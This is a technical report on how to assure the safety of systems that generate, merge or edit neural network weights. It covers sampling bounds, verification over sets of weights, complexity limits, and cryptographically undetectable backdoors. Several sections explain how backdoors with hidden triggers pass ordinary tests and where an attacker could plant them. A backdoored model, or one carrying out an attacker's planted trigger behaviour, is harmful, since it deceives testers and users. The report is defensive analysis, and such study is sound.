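# Safety assurance for systems that generate or edit other models' weights

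## Systems that produce weights, and what it means to assure them

A weight generator is a system that outputs the weights of a neural network, or a change to them. The resulting model then does the task, such as writing text, sorting images or steering a machine. Some weight generators are themselves neural networks, including general-purpose language models, while others are a few lines of arithmetic. People use them because they can skip much or all of the training that a new model would otherwise need. This also creates the safety problem, because one weight generator can produce far more models than anyone can test.

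Weights are the numbers inside a network that determine what it does. A layer takes a list of numbers $x$, multiplies it by a grid of weights $W$, and passes the result $Wx$ to the next layer after some further processing. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) compares each weight to a knob. In ordinary training, an engineer chooses the shape of the network, the data and a loss, which is a number for how wrong the network's outputs are. An algorithm then repeatedly turns all the knobs slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This is called gradient descent because the direction comes from a quantity called the gradient. After training, the weights are fixed, and every user gets the same file of numbers. Reading the file is not much help to a human, because a single weight does not necessarily have a clear meaning as a named function in a program does (Franzen,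 2026, *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*).

Ordinary safety testing leans on the fact that the file is fixed. A tester takes one set of weights $\theta$, runs the model on $n$ prompts, and has people or another model judge whether each answer is harmful. The result is a rate:

$$\hat r(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h\big(f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's answer to prompt $x_i$, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Six harmful answers to 500 prompts give a rate of 1.2%. This rate is imperfect, since the prompts may not resemble real use and judges make mistakes, but it describes the same weights that people will use.

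With a weight generator $G$, the weights are also an output, $\theta = G(c)$. The condition $c$ specifies what the generator should produce, and can be a task description, a document or a set of mixing coefficients, for example. The harm rate is now a function of $c$, so a test at one condition measures only one member of the output family, the set of all models that $G$ can produce.

### Six kinds of weight generator

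The oldest idea of the six in spirit, and the simplest to write down, is the hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network:

$$W = G(c)$$

*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a hypernetwork learns. The hypernetwork outputs weights, the target network runs the task with them, and the error flows back through the target into the hypernetwork. Training updates only the hypernetwork's own weights. For example, a server could receive a short numerical code for each phone on a network and send back a small text-prediction model suited to that phone's owner. The server would store one hypernetwork and no phone models, because it could regenerate any of them from its code.

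Putting out every weight of a large language model this way is impractical, so for large models the generator usually puts out an adapter, a small change that sits on top of frozen weights. The standard form comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, which stands for low-rank adaptation. They leave the original matrix $W_0$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, as it is and add the product of two thin matrices:

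$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times k}$$

The rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ maps those to the $d$ outputs. In GPT-3, a square matrix of width 12,288 has 150,994,944 weights. With $r = 4$, $B$ and $A$ together have 2 × 12,288 × 4 = 98,304, which is 1,536 times fewer. The query and value matrices in a layer's attention mechanism are both this size, so adapting the two takes 196,608 numbers.

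The formula does not guarantee that a small adapter makes only a small change in behaviour. The rank limits how many independent directions the change can have, but not how large the change can be. Hu and colleagues present it as an advantage that one can add $BA$ into $W_0$ and store the sum. The merged model runs as fast as the original, but its file no longer contains a separate adapter to inspect.

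An adapter generator $G$ takes a condition $c$ and produces matrices $B_l$ and $A_l$ for each adapted layer $l$, $\{(B_l, A_l)\} = G(c)$. In *Text-to-LoRA* by Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025), the condition is a plain-language description of a task, such as "solve arithmetic word problems", and a hypernetwork produces the adapter in a single pass. In *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), by Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, the condition is a document. They trained the hypernetwork so that a model with the adapter, but without the document, answers as the original model would with the document in its prompt. Their system cuts a long document into chunks and makes a rank-8 block for each, so a longer document gets an adapter of higher rank. They also suggest that standing safety instructions, which developers now keep in the prompt, are good candidates for conversion into adapters. That would save computation,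 but it would replace a readable rule with weights that people can't read.

By October 2026, Devine, Ryan and colleagues had built an adapter generator for a language model with 284 billion parameters (*Internalizer*, 2026). The generator computes one general-purpose block and appends it to every adapter, regardless of the document, so a fault in that block would be present in every model it makes for that base model. Most of the generator can also be reused across base models, with thin connecting layers for each. Most adapter generators are built as hypernetworks, so the two kinds overlap, but an adapter works only in combination with its frozen base model, so attaching the same generator to a new base model produces a new family of outputs.

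Learned optimizers work more slowly. In ordinary training the rule for turning the knobs is a fixed formula. Plain gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient, and Adam, a widely used refinement, also keeps running averages of past gradients. A learned optimizer puts a trained network $f$ in place of the formula:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + f(g_t, s_t)$$

The gradient at step $t$ is $g_t$, and $s_t$ is the optimizer's state, which stores information from earlier steps. For example, a network might be trained to optimize thousands of small image classifiers and then be used to train a new one. The condition is the training data and the starting weights, and the finished model is the sum of a long series of updates, none of which means much alone. Han and colleagues describe a related method, in which a network predicts the weights' upcoming values from their past changes so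 that training can skip ahead.

Model merging needs no trained generator at all. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, define it as combining the parameters of several networks into one without additional training. The usual building block is the task vector, a fine-tuned model's weights minus those of the model it started from: $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$. A merged model is the base plus a weighted sum of task vectors:

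$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i$$

Someone with a medical model and a French model, both fine-tuned from the same base, might set both coefficients to 0.5 to try to get a model that discusses medicine in French. When the two coefficients add up to 1, as they do here, the base cancels out and the formula is a weighted average of the two models.

The shared base matters a good deal because two networks trained separately may have the same feature in different places, and averaging them mixes up unrelated parts. This can happen because shuffling the units within a layer doesn't change what a network computes, as long as the next layer is rewired to match. Song and Zheng explain that models fine-tuned from one base mostly keep their units lined up. In merging, the condition is the choice of models as well as the coefficients, and the models often come from strangers who posted them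 online.

A weight-space generative model treats finished networks as its training data, much as an image generator treats photographs:

$$W \sim p(W \mid c)$$

The symbol $\sim$ means that the weights are a random draw from a distribution the model has learned. In the diffusion version, training adds noise to real weights and a network learns to remove it. Generation starts from pure noise and removes noise until a usable set of weights is left. Trained on ten thousand small networks that recognise handwritten digits, such a model could generate another. Training data is plentiful. *Position*, a paper arguing that generative modelling of weights should become a standard tool, puts the number of trained weight sets in existence in the millions. The condition $c$ is optional. Without it, the only input is noise, which gives a reviewer no statement of intent to check.

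The last kind, weight editing, starts from an existing model and a request:

$$\theta' = \theta + \Delta(\theta, c)$$

A company that moves its head office may want its assistant to name the new city without being retrained. An editing algorithm can do this by finding where the model stores the old association and computing a correction. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) describes such methods as computing low-rank updates from statistics of the model's own processing and from target values found with gradients. A general-purpose language model can instead read another network's weights and write new values directly, without gradient training. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues named this practice weight-space programming in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026). The language model can also write a small network from scratch. According to *Training Vision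 Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026), the difference between the two approaches is that the language model replaces the algorithm and chooses what to inspect and what to write.

This difference matters a great deal for assurance, because an outsider can study and rerun the procedure behind an algorithm's correction, while a language model's correction follows from reasoning that may go differently the next time, even with the same request. The "generator" is then the language model together with its instructions and tools, and a change to any of these could change what it writes.

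### Three claims that sound alike

Safety assurance, for present purposes, is evidence and argument that a system's harmful behaviour stays within a stated limit in a stated use. Suppose the limit is a harm rate of $\varepsilon$, and write $r(\theta)$ for a model's true harm rate in that use, which the test figure $\hat r(\theta)$ estimates. Someone who calls a weight generator "safe" could mean any of the following:

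1. This output is safe: $r(G(c_0)) \le \varepsilon$ for one particular condition $c_0$.
2. Outputs are safe on average over expected conditions: $\mathbb{E}_{c\sim D}\,[\,r(G(c))\,] \le \varepsilon$, where $D$ is the mix of conditions that the developer expects.
3. No reachable output is unsafe: $r(G(c)) \le \varepsilon$ for every condition $c$ that anyone could supply.

A hypothetical case shows how these claims differ. A company makes an adapter for each document its customers upload and sets a limit of 1% on the harm rate. One adapter in 10,000 answers every harmful request, and the rest answer none. The average harm rate is 0.01%, a hundredth of the limit, so the claim about averages is true. The claim about a single output is true for nearly every adapter. The claim about all reachable outputs is false, and after a million uploads the company will have distributed about a hundred bad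 adapters.

Whether that is tolerable depends mostly on who picks the documents. If customers upload their invoices and manuals, a hundred bad adapters may do little damage, since few of those customers will ever make a harmful request. But a customer who wants a bad adapter can try document after document, or work out which kind produces one, and needs to succeed only once. The 0.01% figure doesn't apply to this customer, because it was an average over $D$, which described honest customers.

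Even without an attacker, an average also hides how failures are distributed across models. A mean harm rate of 1% could come from a family in which every model fails on one prompt in a hundred, or from a family in which one model in a hundred fails on every prompt. These cases need different remedies. A more informative claim is that the share of generated models whose harm rate exceeds the limit, $P_{c\sim D}\big(r(G(c)) > \varepsilon\big)$, is below some small $\delta$.

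The word "reachable" also needs care, because the set it refers to can be enormous. Suppose a generator accepts any document of up to 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are $100{,}000^{4096} = 10^{20480}$ possible documents at full length alone. Merging 20 task vectors with coefficients from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 allows $11^{20}$ combinations, or about $7 \times 10^{20}$, and in practice coefficients can also fall between those steps.

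These counts exaggerate the variety. Most strings of tokens are gibberish, many documents would give nearly the same adapter, and different weights can compute exactly the same function, as with the shuffled units above. The number of distinct behaviours might therefore be far smaller than the number of conditions, but we cannot assume that it is small enough to test them all, or that the dangerous behaviours are spread evenly. Random sampling can support the claim about averages, but establishing the claim about every reachable output requires a proof or a restriction on what is reachable.

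Suppose a developer tests fifty generated adapters, finds no problems and writes that "the adapters are safe". The evidence covers those fifty adapters and, if the developer drew the conditions fairly from $D$, the average over $D$. A customer could easily read the statement as a promise about the adapter they will generate tomorrow from a document no one has seen yet.

### What can be assured

Assurance can apply to the generator, the condition, each output, and the deployed system around it. Assurance at each of these four points supports different claims and fails in different ways.

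Assuring the generator is attractive because anything established about it holds for everything it produces. A reviewer can examine the generator's training data and limit which weights it can change. An adapter generator that writes only to certain matrices at a fixed rank cannot alter the rest of the network, whatever document it receives. That limit is certain, but it applies to weights, and the goal is to limit behaviour. Han and colleagues want future generators to build safety rules into the generation process so that people can audit the results, but they describe controllability as an open problem and security in the area as "largely unexplored". Any assurance of this kind also lapses when the developer retrains the generator or moves it to a new base model.

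The condition is easier to check. An operator can screen task descriptions, accept only documents from known sources, or restrict merging to models with a traceable history. These checks shrink the reachable set, which is almost the only practical way to make a claim about the whole set more feasible. But they assume that a harmful output comes from a recognisably harmful condition, and the definition of $G$ does not require this. Reviewers also cannot interpret some conditions, such as a numerical code for a phone or a noise vector.

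Testing each output means running the ordinary safety test on each new model before release. This directly addresses the claim about a single output and works for any kind of generator, but it can take far more compute than generating the weights. An adapter generator may need one pass to make an adapter, while a test with 500 prompts and 200-token answers needs about 100,000 passes through the adapted model, because a language model normally produces one token per pass. If a service exists because its adapters are nearly instant, its operator has a strong reason to test fewer prompts or only some of the adapters. The safety argument would then again be about averages rather than each output.

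The deployed system is everything around the weights: filters on requests and answers, limits on what actions the model may take, logs, and a way to restore the previous version. These safeguards can work even when no one knows what the weights will do. If a weight generator wrote the network that steers a tractor, a mechanical stop on the steering angle would limit the damage from bad weights without any analysis of the network. But the safeguards are not part of the weights, so someone who downloads the weights gets none of the filters.

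An assurance argument will normally combine these, and it must be clear which part supports which claim. An argument that relies on screening the documents and filtering the answers may be good for a hosted service but is poor for the same adapters released as downloadable files.

### What counts as a failure

Lost refusals are the failure people tend to think of first. For example, a base model might refuse to explain how to poison someone, but explain it once an adapter for chemistry tutoring is added. This can happen without anyone intending it. The natural way to measure it is to compare the new model's harm rate with the base model's on the same prompts, since the base model may not have been perfect either.

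Side effects are changes outside what the condition asked for. The edit that changes where the model says the company's head office is might also change where it says the warehouses are, or make the assistant worse at arithmetic. Lost refusals can be seen as the side effect that safety researchers care about most, but other side effects should be tested separately, because a medical assistant that starts getting doses wrong can hurt people without answering a request it should have refused. No one can list everything the condition did not mention, so testers pick a sample of unrelated abilities and hope that damage shows up there.

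A model can also simply malfunction. A language model might repeat itself endlessly or produce nonsense, and a controller might drive into a ditch. For a chatbot, this is often more a matter of quality than safety, but it still complicates safety testing. A model that outputs only nonsense never gives a harmful answer, so its harm rate is zero. A low harm rate is therefore meaningful only alongside evidence that the model can do its job.

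Hidden behaviour is harmful behaviour that does not appear under ordinary testing. The standard example is a backdoor, which makes a model do what an attacker planned only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase or a small mark in the corner of an image. Otherwise the model acts normally and passes its tests. An attacker could target a weight generator in several ways, such as through a document that someone else will upload, a model posted for others to merge, or the generator's own training data. These attacks require very different degrees of access, so a result about one of them is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker had access to.

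The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants. If testers put the trigger into 200 prompts and the model misbehaves on 170, the rate is 85%. Testers also need to measure the rate on the same prompts without the trigger. If this is also 85%, the model is unsafe with or without the trigger, and an ordinary test would catch it. If it is near zero, the model has a working backdoor, and a tester who does not know the trigger could run thousands of ordinary prompts and record a harm rate close to zero.

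## What mathematics can establish about a whole family of models

The surest way to show that no reachable output is unsafe is to test every one, which is practical for a small family but quickly becomes impractical as the family grows. A library of twenty adapters that users can switch on in any combination has $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ settings, of which 1,048,555 combine two or more adapters. If each adapter can instead be off or at one of three strengths, there are $4^{20}$ settings, about $10^{12}$. At one minute per test, testing every on-off combination would take about two years, and testing every setting with three strengths would take about two million years.

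Testing the twenty adapters separately doesn't solve this problem, because two adapters that are each safe can produce an unsafe model when combined. Most claims about a family therefore have to be inferred from a small part of it, and statistical inference is the easiest kind.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a share $p$ of a generator's outputs would fail the safety test, and a tester draws $n$ outputs independently from the expected mix of conditions $D$. The chance that all of them pass is $(1-p)^n$. If that chance is under 5%, a clean result would be surprising, and the tester can reject that value of $p$. The largest value that survives is

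$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $\ln 0.05 \approx -2.996$ and the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. So after 300 clean outputs, the failing share is at most about 1%, at 95% confidence. One failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The formula does not include the size of the family, so three hundred tests are as informative about $10^{12}$ models as about a million. This makes sampling attractive, but a 1% bound still allows up to 10,000 bad models in a family of a million. Lowering the bound to one model in a million requires about three million clean results.

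The 5% limits how often luck misleads the tester in a single round, so the overall risk grows with repeated attempts. Suppose a developer tests 300 outputs, finds a failure, retrains the generator and starts again with a fresh 300. If the failing share stays at 1% despite the retraining, the chance of at least one clean round in twenty attempts is 63%. The usual remedy is to divide the allowed error among the attempts. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which concerns models that turn images and instructions into actions, does this when it certifies $K$ settings together, requiring each to pass at an error level of $\delta/K$ instead of $\delta$. For twenty rounds, the developer would need about 600 clean outputs in a round instead of 300. The increase is modest because the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of $K$.

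A larger correction comes from the test itself. If it catches a bad model only with probability $s$, a randomly drawn output fails the test with probability $ps$, and the bound becomes

$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{ns}$$

Veterinary epidemiologists have worked on this problem for four decades, because they need to argue that a herd or country is free from an infection after testing only some animals with an imperfect test. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* gives the expected number of true positives as sample size times prevalence times sensitivity, which is the $nps$ in the formula above. In a review of methods used for cattle diseases, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) point out that absolute proof would require a perfect test on every individual. Epidemiologists instead claim that the infection, if present at all, is below a stated level.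 The corresponding claim for a weight generator is that the share of bad models is below $\delta$.

For generated models, $s$ depends on how many prompts each model is tested on. A model that answers one prompt in a hundred harmfully has a 63% chance of giving at least one harmful answer in 100 prompts, so if 300 models pass 100 prompts each, the bound is about 1.6% rather than 1%. For a backdoored model whose trigger the tester doesn't know, $s$ may be close to zero. At $s = 0.01$, the bound for 300 passing models reaches 100%, so the tests rule out practically nothing. The tester has to estimate $s$ on models already known to be bad, which may be easier to catch than those not yet identified.

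The epidemiologists also sample unevenly on purpose. Meletis and colleagues describe risk-based sampling, in which inspectors concentrate on the herds most likely to carry the infection. A tester of adapters could likewise oversample documents about weapons or medicine. This makes it more likely to find a fault if there is one, but turning a clean result into a bound for the whole family then takes an estimate of how much riskier those documents are. (False alarms don't weaken these bounds, provided someone follows up each alarm, though they have costs of their own in screening.)

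A developer might care less about the number of failures than about whether some type of failure is still undiscovered. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next output contains a type of failure not yet seen. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks it and whenever they decide to stop testing, which the plain $3/n$ rule does not guarantee. The paper also shows that nobody can compute a useful bound before seeing data, because without assumptions about the inputs, failures could be spread over so many rare types that nearly every new failure is of a new type, however long testing goes on. Li, Hays and colleagues designed the method for a single system and tested it on records of real coding-agent sessions, but the same mathematics should apply if each "output"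 is a newly generated model together with its test answers.

Improving on the $3/n$ bound requires an assumption about how rare cases behave. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to produce a harmful behaviour, and find that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. This let them forecast risks at up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. They varied the queries to a model, however, so whether the worst members of an output family follow a similarly regular pattern is a separate empirical question. A generator that fails only in one small region may show no pattern until someone tests that region.

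### When someone else picks the conditions

Each of these bounds applies only to $D$, which can change. Suppose one upload in a hundred is a scanned medical record, and every adapter made from such a record is bad. A sample of 300 uploads has about a 5% chance of including none of these records. If that happens, the developer correctly reports that at most 1% of adapters fail. If a hospital then signs up and scanned medical records become half of all uploads, half of the new adapters will be bad.

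In general, if no condition is more than $w$ times as common in real use as in the test mix, the failing share in real use is at most $w$ times the bound:

$$p_{\text{use}} \le w\,p_{\text{test}} \lesssim \frac{3w}{n}$$

In the hospital case, $w$ is 50, so the 1% becomes 50%. Li and colleagues extend their method to cases where the test mix differs from the deployment mix, but only when the difference is known. A developer could therefore account for the hospital only by knowing about it in advance.

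Someone who deliberately looks for a bad output puts all the weight on one condition, so there is no useful $w$. An attacker who doesn't know which documents produce bad adapters can sample at random, with the same odds of finding one as a tester. If 1% of documents produce a bad adapter, about 300 random documents give a 95% chance of finding one. If one in 10,000 does, it takes about 30,000 documents, or a little over eight hours at one adapter per second. An attacker who has learned which documents work needs fewer attempts.

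### Do nearby conditions give similar models?

A tester might hope to cover the untested conditions by continuity. If merging at a coefficient of 0.50 gives a safe model, then surely 0.51 does too. To turn this into an argument, one has to assume that the harm rate is Lipschitz, which means that it can't change faster than some constant $L$ times the distance between conditions:

$$|\,r(G(c)) - r(G(c'))\,| \le L\,\|c - c'\|$$

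Given $L$, the tester chooses a grid of conditions to test. If every condition is within a distance $\eta$ of a tested one, the harm rate anywhere is at most the worst tested rate plus $L\eta$. For example, with one merging coefficient from 0 to 1 and ten evenly spaced tests, including the ends, every coefficient is within 1/18 of a tested one. If $L$ is 0.2, testing these ten models is enough to show that no coefficient's harm rate exceeds the worst tested rate by more than about 1.1 percentage points.

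Each added axis multiplies the number of tests and weakens the guarantee. Ten points on each of ten axes make $10^{10}$ tests, which would take about 19,000 years at a minute each. The guarantee weakens because the center of a cell is farther from its corners in higher dimensions. In ten dimensions the distance is $\sqrt{10}/18$, or about 0.18, so the same $L$ now allows a gap of 3.5 percentage points.

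A more basic problem is that the tester doesn't know $L$. Part of it is easy to work out for merging, since changing a coefficient by 0.01 changes the weights by exactly 0.01 times the task vector, but how much that changes the answers depends on the whole network. If the model always outputs its most likely next token, a tiny change in the weights can switch it from refusing to complying. For an adapter generator that reads documents, it's unclear what "nearby" should mean, since deleting the word "not" is a very small edit that can reverse a document's meaning. Estimating $L$ from pairs of tested conditions brings back the sampling problem, because a random sample of pairs can easily miss a place where behavior changes abruptly.

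Trigger-dependent behaviour can cause such a steep change in the harm rate. Suppose the trigger is in the condition and the harm rate rises from 0 to 1 within a distance of 0.001. Then $L$ is at least 1,000. To guarantee a gap of at most one percentage point, the grid would need 50,000 points on one axis, and more than $10^{46}$ points on ten axes.

If the trigger is in the prompt, the Lipschitz assumption can be true and still useless. Every model in the family could have a harm rate of zero on ordinary prompts, so that $L = 0$ and one test covers the whole family, yet every model could misbehave when the prompt contains the trigger. Smoothness inside the network doesn't rule out backdoors either. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) constructs backdoors in networks whose later layers must be smooth in both directions. In those layers,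 a small change in input cannot cause a large change in output, and a large change in input cannot cause only a small change in output. The backdoor makes two very different inputs to the network produce almost the same output, which a Lipschitz limit on how far apart outputs can be does not prevent.

### Proofs over a set of weights

Formal verification proves that a property holds instead of testing a sample. Normally the verifier takes fixed weights and proves that every input in some region gives an acceptable output. To cover a family of models, it has to prove this for every choice of weights in a set.

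A tiny steering network is enough to show how this goes. Its input is fixed at 2, and it has one uncertain weight $w$, which can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. It computes

$$z = 2w, \qquad a = \mathrm{ReLU}(z), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 0.5), \qquad y = a - b$$

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The requirement is that the steering command $y$ never exceeds 0.7.

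Interval propagation carries a lower and an upper bound through each step. Here $z$ lies in [0.8, 1.2], so $a$ lies in [0.8, 1.2] and $b$ in [0.3, 0.7]. This gives $y$ a lower bound of 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 and an upper bound of 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Since 0.9 is over the limit, the proof fails, even though the network stays within the limit. Reaching 0.9 would require $w$ to be 0.6 when computing $a$ and 0.4 when computing $b$, but the intervals don't record that both use the same weight.

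A star set keeps track. It describes a set as a centre plus a weighted sum of directions, with linear limits on the weighting variables:

$$\Big\{\, c + \sum_i \alpha_i v_i \;:\; P\alpha \le q \,\Big\}$$

In the example, the weight is $w = 0.5 + 0.1\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between −1 and 1. Then $z = 1 + 0.2\alpha$, which is always positive, so $a = 1 + 0.2\alpha$. Likewise, $b = 0.5 + 0.2\alpha$. Subtracting $b$ from $a$ gives $y = 0.5$ for every allowed weight, so the requirement holds.

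Two things spoil this in larger networks. When a ReLU's input could be positive or negative, the verifier must either split the problem into two cases or enclose both in a looser shape, and splitting on every unit doubles the number of cases each time. The other difficulty is specific to uncertain weights. Let the input vary as well, as $2 + 0.1\beta$. The product of weight and input is now

$$(0.5 + 0.1\alpha)(2 + 0.1\beta) = 1 + 0.2\alpha + 0.05\beta + 0.01\,\alpha\beta$$

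and the last term is not linear. The verifier can replace $\alpha\beta$ with a new variable between −1 and 1, which is safe but forgets where it came from, so the bound loosens. The same happens when two successive layers both have uncertain weights. In a merged model, the coefficient typically enters every layer, so its powers multiply up through the network even if there is only one coefficient.

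In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) present a verification tool that includes star sets for uncertain weights. If only one layer is uncertain and the input is a single point, the set is exact for that layer. Otherwise, the tool computes a safe overestimate. They tested it on a classifier of handwritten digits with about 1.6 million weights and five hidden layers, which narrow from 1,024 units to 256. When every weight in the fourth layer could vary by 0.2% of that layer's weight range, the tool proved that the classification was safe for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The overestimate was too loose to decide the remaining images, so they are not known failures.

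That guarantee covers infinitely many networks, but they are much smaller than the models this report concerns. The adapter generator that Devine and colleagues built serves a base model with 284 billion parameters, about 180,000 times as many as those networks have. The tool also does not yet handle attention or models that generate text token by token, which excludes today's language models. Finally, a verifier can check that a network still recognises a 7 because that is a condition on numbers, but nobody has a formula for whether an answer about chemistry is harmful.

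Tumlin and colleagues also include a probabilistic mode for networks that are too large for exact analysis. On a small object detector, it used 9,230 calibration samples per property to reach 99.9% confidence that at least 99.9% of inputs from the sampling distribution stay within the computed set. The computation required depends on running the network rather than analysing its internals. The guarantee again covers only the sampling distribution, so it may not hold when someone else chooses the inputs.

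### Reusing one proof for the next model

If a family is too large for one proof, perhaps most of the work of verifying one member can be reused for the others. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) uses a finished proof for one network to verify an altered version with the same architecture. The verifier computes a lower bound on the output and, when the bound is too weak, splits the problem according to whether some ReLU's input is positive. The record of splits forms a tree. In the paper's worked example, the original proof needed nine bounding steps. The altered network needed the same splits, so the verifier could go straight to the five subproblems at the ends of the branches. Dropping a split that had helped little reduced the five to three.

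The average speedup was 2.4 times on image classifiers and 3.8 times on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Ugare and colleagues prove that the tree stays the same if the weight changes are within certain bounds, and they found that the trees are similar in practice beyond those bounds. The verifier still checks the altered network, so a poor starting tree slows verification but doesn't make the result wrong. But a constant speedup helps little when the number of combinations grows exponentially. Verifying 1,048,555 combinations 2.4 times faster takes as long as verifying about 437,000 from scratch.

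A different kind of proof reuse may suit weight generators better. In *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2022) prove once that everything in some region at a middle layer leads to a correct output. When a new set of inputs lands inside that region, the verifier can stop there because the rest of the proof already exists. In their experiments on image classifiers, up to 95% of new cases matched a stored region. They reused proofs within a single network, but the logic depends only on the layers after the stored region. If a generator changes only the early layers, the stored proof should hold for its entire output family, and each new model would need a check only up to the middle layer. Developers could design generators to support this safety argument, at least for networks small enough to verify at all.

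### How hard the worst case is

Better tools will move these limits, and complexity theory gives some idea of how far. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) studies whether any weights within given ranges can make a network produce an unsafe output. For the simplest networks, which have no ReLUs or other nonlinearities, a standard linear program answers the usual verification questions efficiently when the weights are fixed. Wurm proves that when the weights are uncertain, the problem is complete for a class called $\exists\mathbb{R}$, even for these networks. Problems in this class amount to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The class contains all of NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find, and may well be larger.

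The difficulty comes from the product of two unknowns in the example above. Every layer multiplies an uncertain weight by an uncertain value, and a network can chain these products together to encode an arbitrary algebra problem. The result holds even when the allowed ranges shrink as the network grows, so narrowing them does not help. For ReLU networks, proving that all the allowed weights are safe is correspondingly hard ($\forall\mathbb{R}$-complete). Today's exact verifiers translate a network into linear constraints plus yes-or-no choices. Unless $\exists\mathbb{R}$ equals NP, no such translation of reasonable size can handle uncertain weights.

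Wurm also classifies how hard it is to search for backdoors. The search asks whether there is a trigger that forces a given classification on every input, which combines an existence claim with a universal one. For triggers built from a finite set of values, he shows that this is one complexity level harder than certifying that a fixed network is robust. Therefore, no complete backdoor scanner can work by making a modest number of calls to a robustness verifier, unless a widely believed conjecture about complexity classes is false.

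These results describe the worst case. The networks in the proofs encode algebra or logic puzzles, and a network trained to steer a tractor may be far easier to verify, as the 69 digit images suggest. The theorem doesn't apply to a verifier that is allowed to answer "unknown". The proof for uncertain weights also requires some weights to appear in two places in the network and the number of uncertain weights to grow with the problem, so it doesn't show that merging two models with a single coefficient is hard. Wurm leaves open the case of a single uncertain weight.

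Adding a little randomness to a network's weights does not necessarily remove the hard cases. Wurm cites a result by Soltanalian that, under a standard assumption, exact verification stays hard on average when random noise is first added to every weight. That result concerns noise around worst-case networks, and neither result measures how hard it is to verify a real generator's outputs.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

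Cryptography gives a different kind of limit, one that applies to particular models that a malicious trainer can actually make. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a customer who receives a classifier from an untrusted supplier. The supplier holds a secret key that turns any input into a slightly altered one with a different classification. Write $h$ for an honestly trained classifier and $\tilde h$ for a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $A$ gives nearly the same result on both:

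$$\big|\Pr[A(h) = 1] - \Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1]\big| \approx 0$$

where the difference shrinks faster than any polynomial as the security setting increases. They prove two theorems:

- If one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert, then every training procedure has a backdoored version that is undetectable to anyone who can only query the model.
- If certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, then one particular training method, random Fourier features, has a backdoored version that is undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training data.

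The theorem about queries covers every kind of classifier but assumes that the customer never inspects the model's internals. If the customer has full access to the weights, the guarantee covers only networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random. For these networks, the supplier can follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and needs to control only the random numbers. There is a similar result for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks under a different assumption.

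Later work disagrees about how much this threatens ordinary models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 setting gives the customer a known random distribution to compare the weights with, which a pre-trained network with many layers does not have. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) likewise treats full-access undetectability for general models as a question the earlier work left open. Bogdanov and colleagues object that in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the key provides, so having the key gives little advantage. Their own construction fixes this and covers deep networks. It also hides the backdoor statistically, so even unlimited computing power would barely help to distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. But it requires whole-number inputs, smooth later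 layers and a frozen random first layer that compresses the input, and a typical language model isn't built that way.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a defender can reconstruct the secret rule for what counts as a trigger if that rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. Because the model learned the rule from those examples, the defender can learn it too, using as many labelled examples as the attacker did. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked well for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger at work, which may only become available after an incident.

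Kaneko's theorem explicitly excludes attackers who write weights directly or tamper with the randomness of training. This is a problem here because weight generators write weights directly. The theorem might still cover someone who only slips mislabelled examples into a generator's training set, but it doesn't cover someone who controls the generator.

Rerunning the generator is a partial defence. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest in the 2022 paper that a customer could demand proof that the supplier ran the training correctly, including proof that the random numbers were drawn at random. This takes a lot of computation for long training runs, but anyone with the input models can repeat a merge and compare the files. An operator can also supply the noise for a weight-space generative model instead of accepting the vendor's. These checks establish that $\theta = G(c)$, but if $G$ or one of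 the merged models has a backdoor, the rerun will reproduce it.

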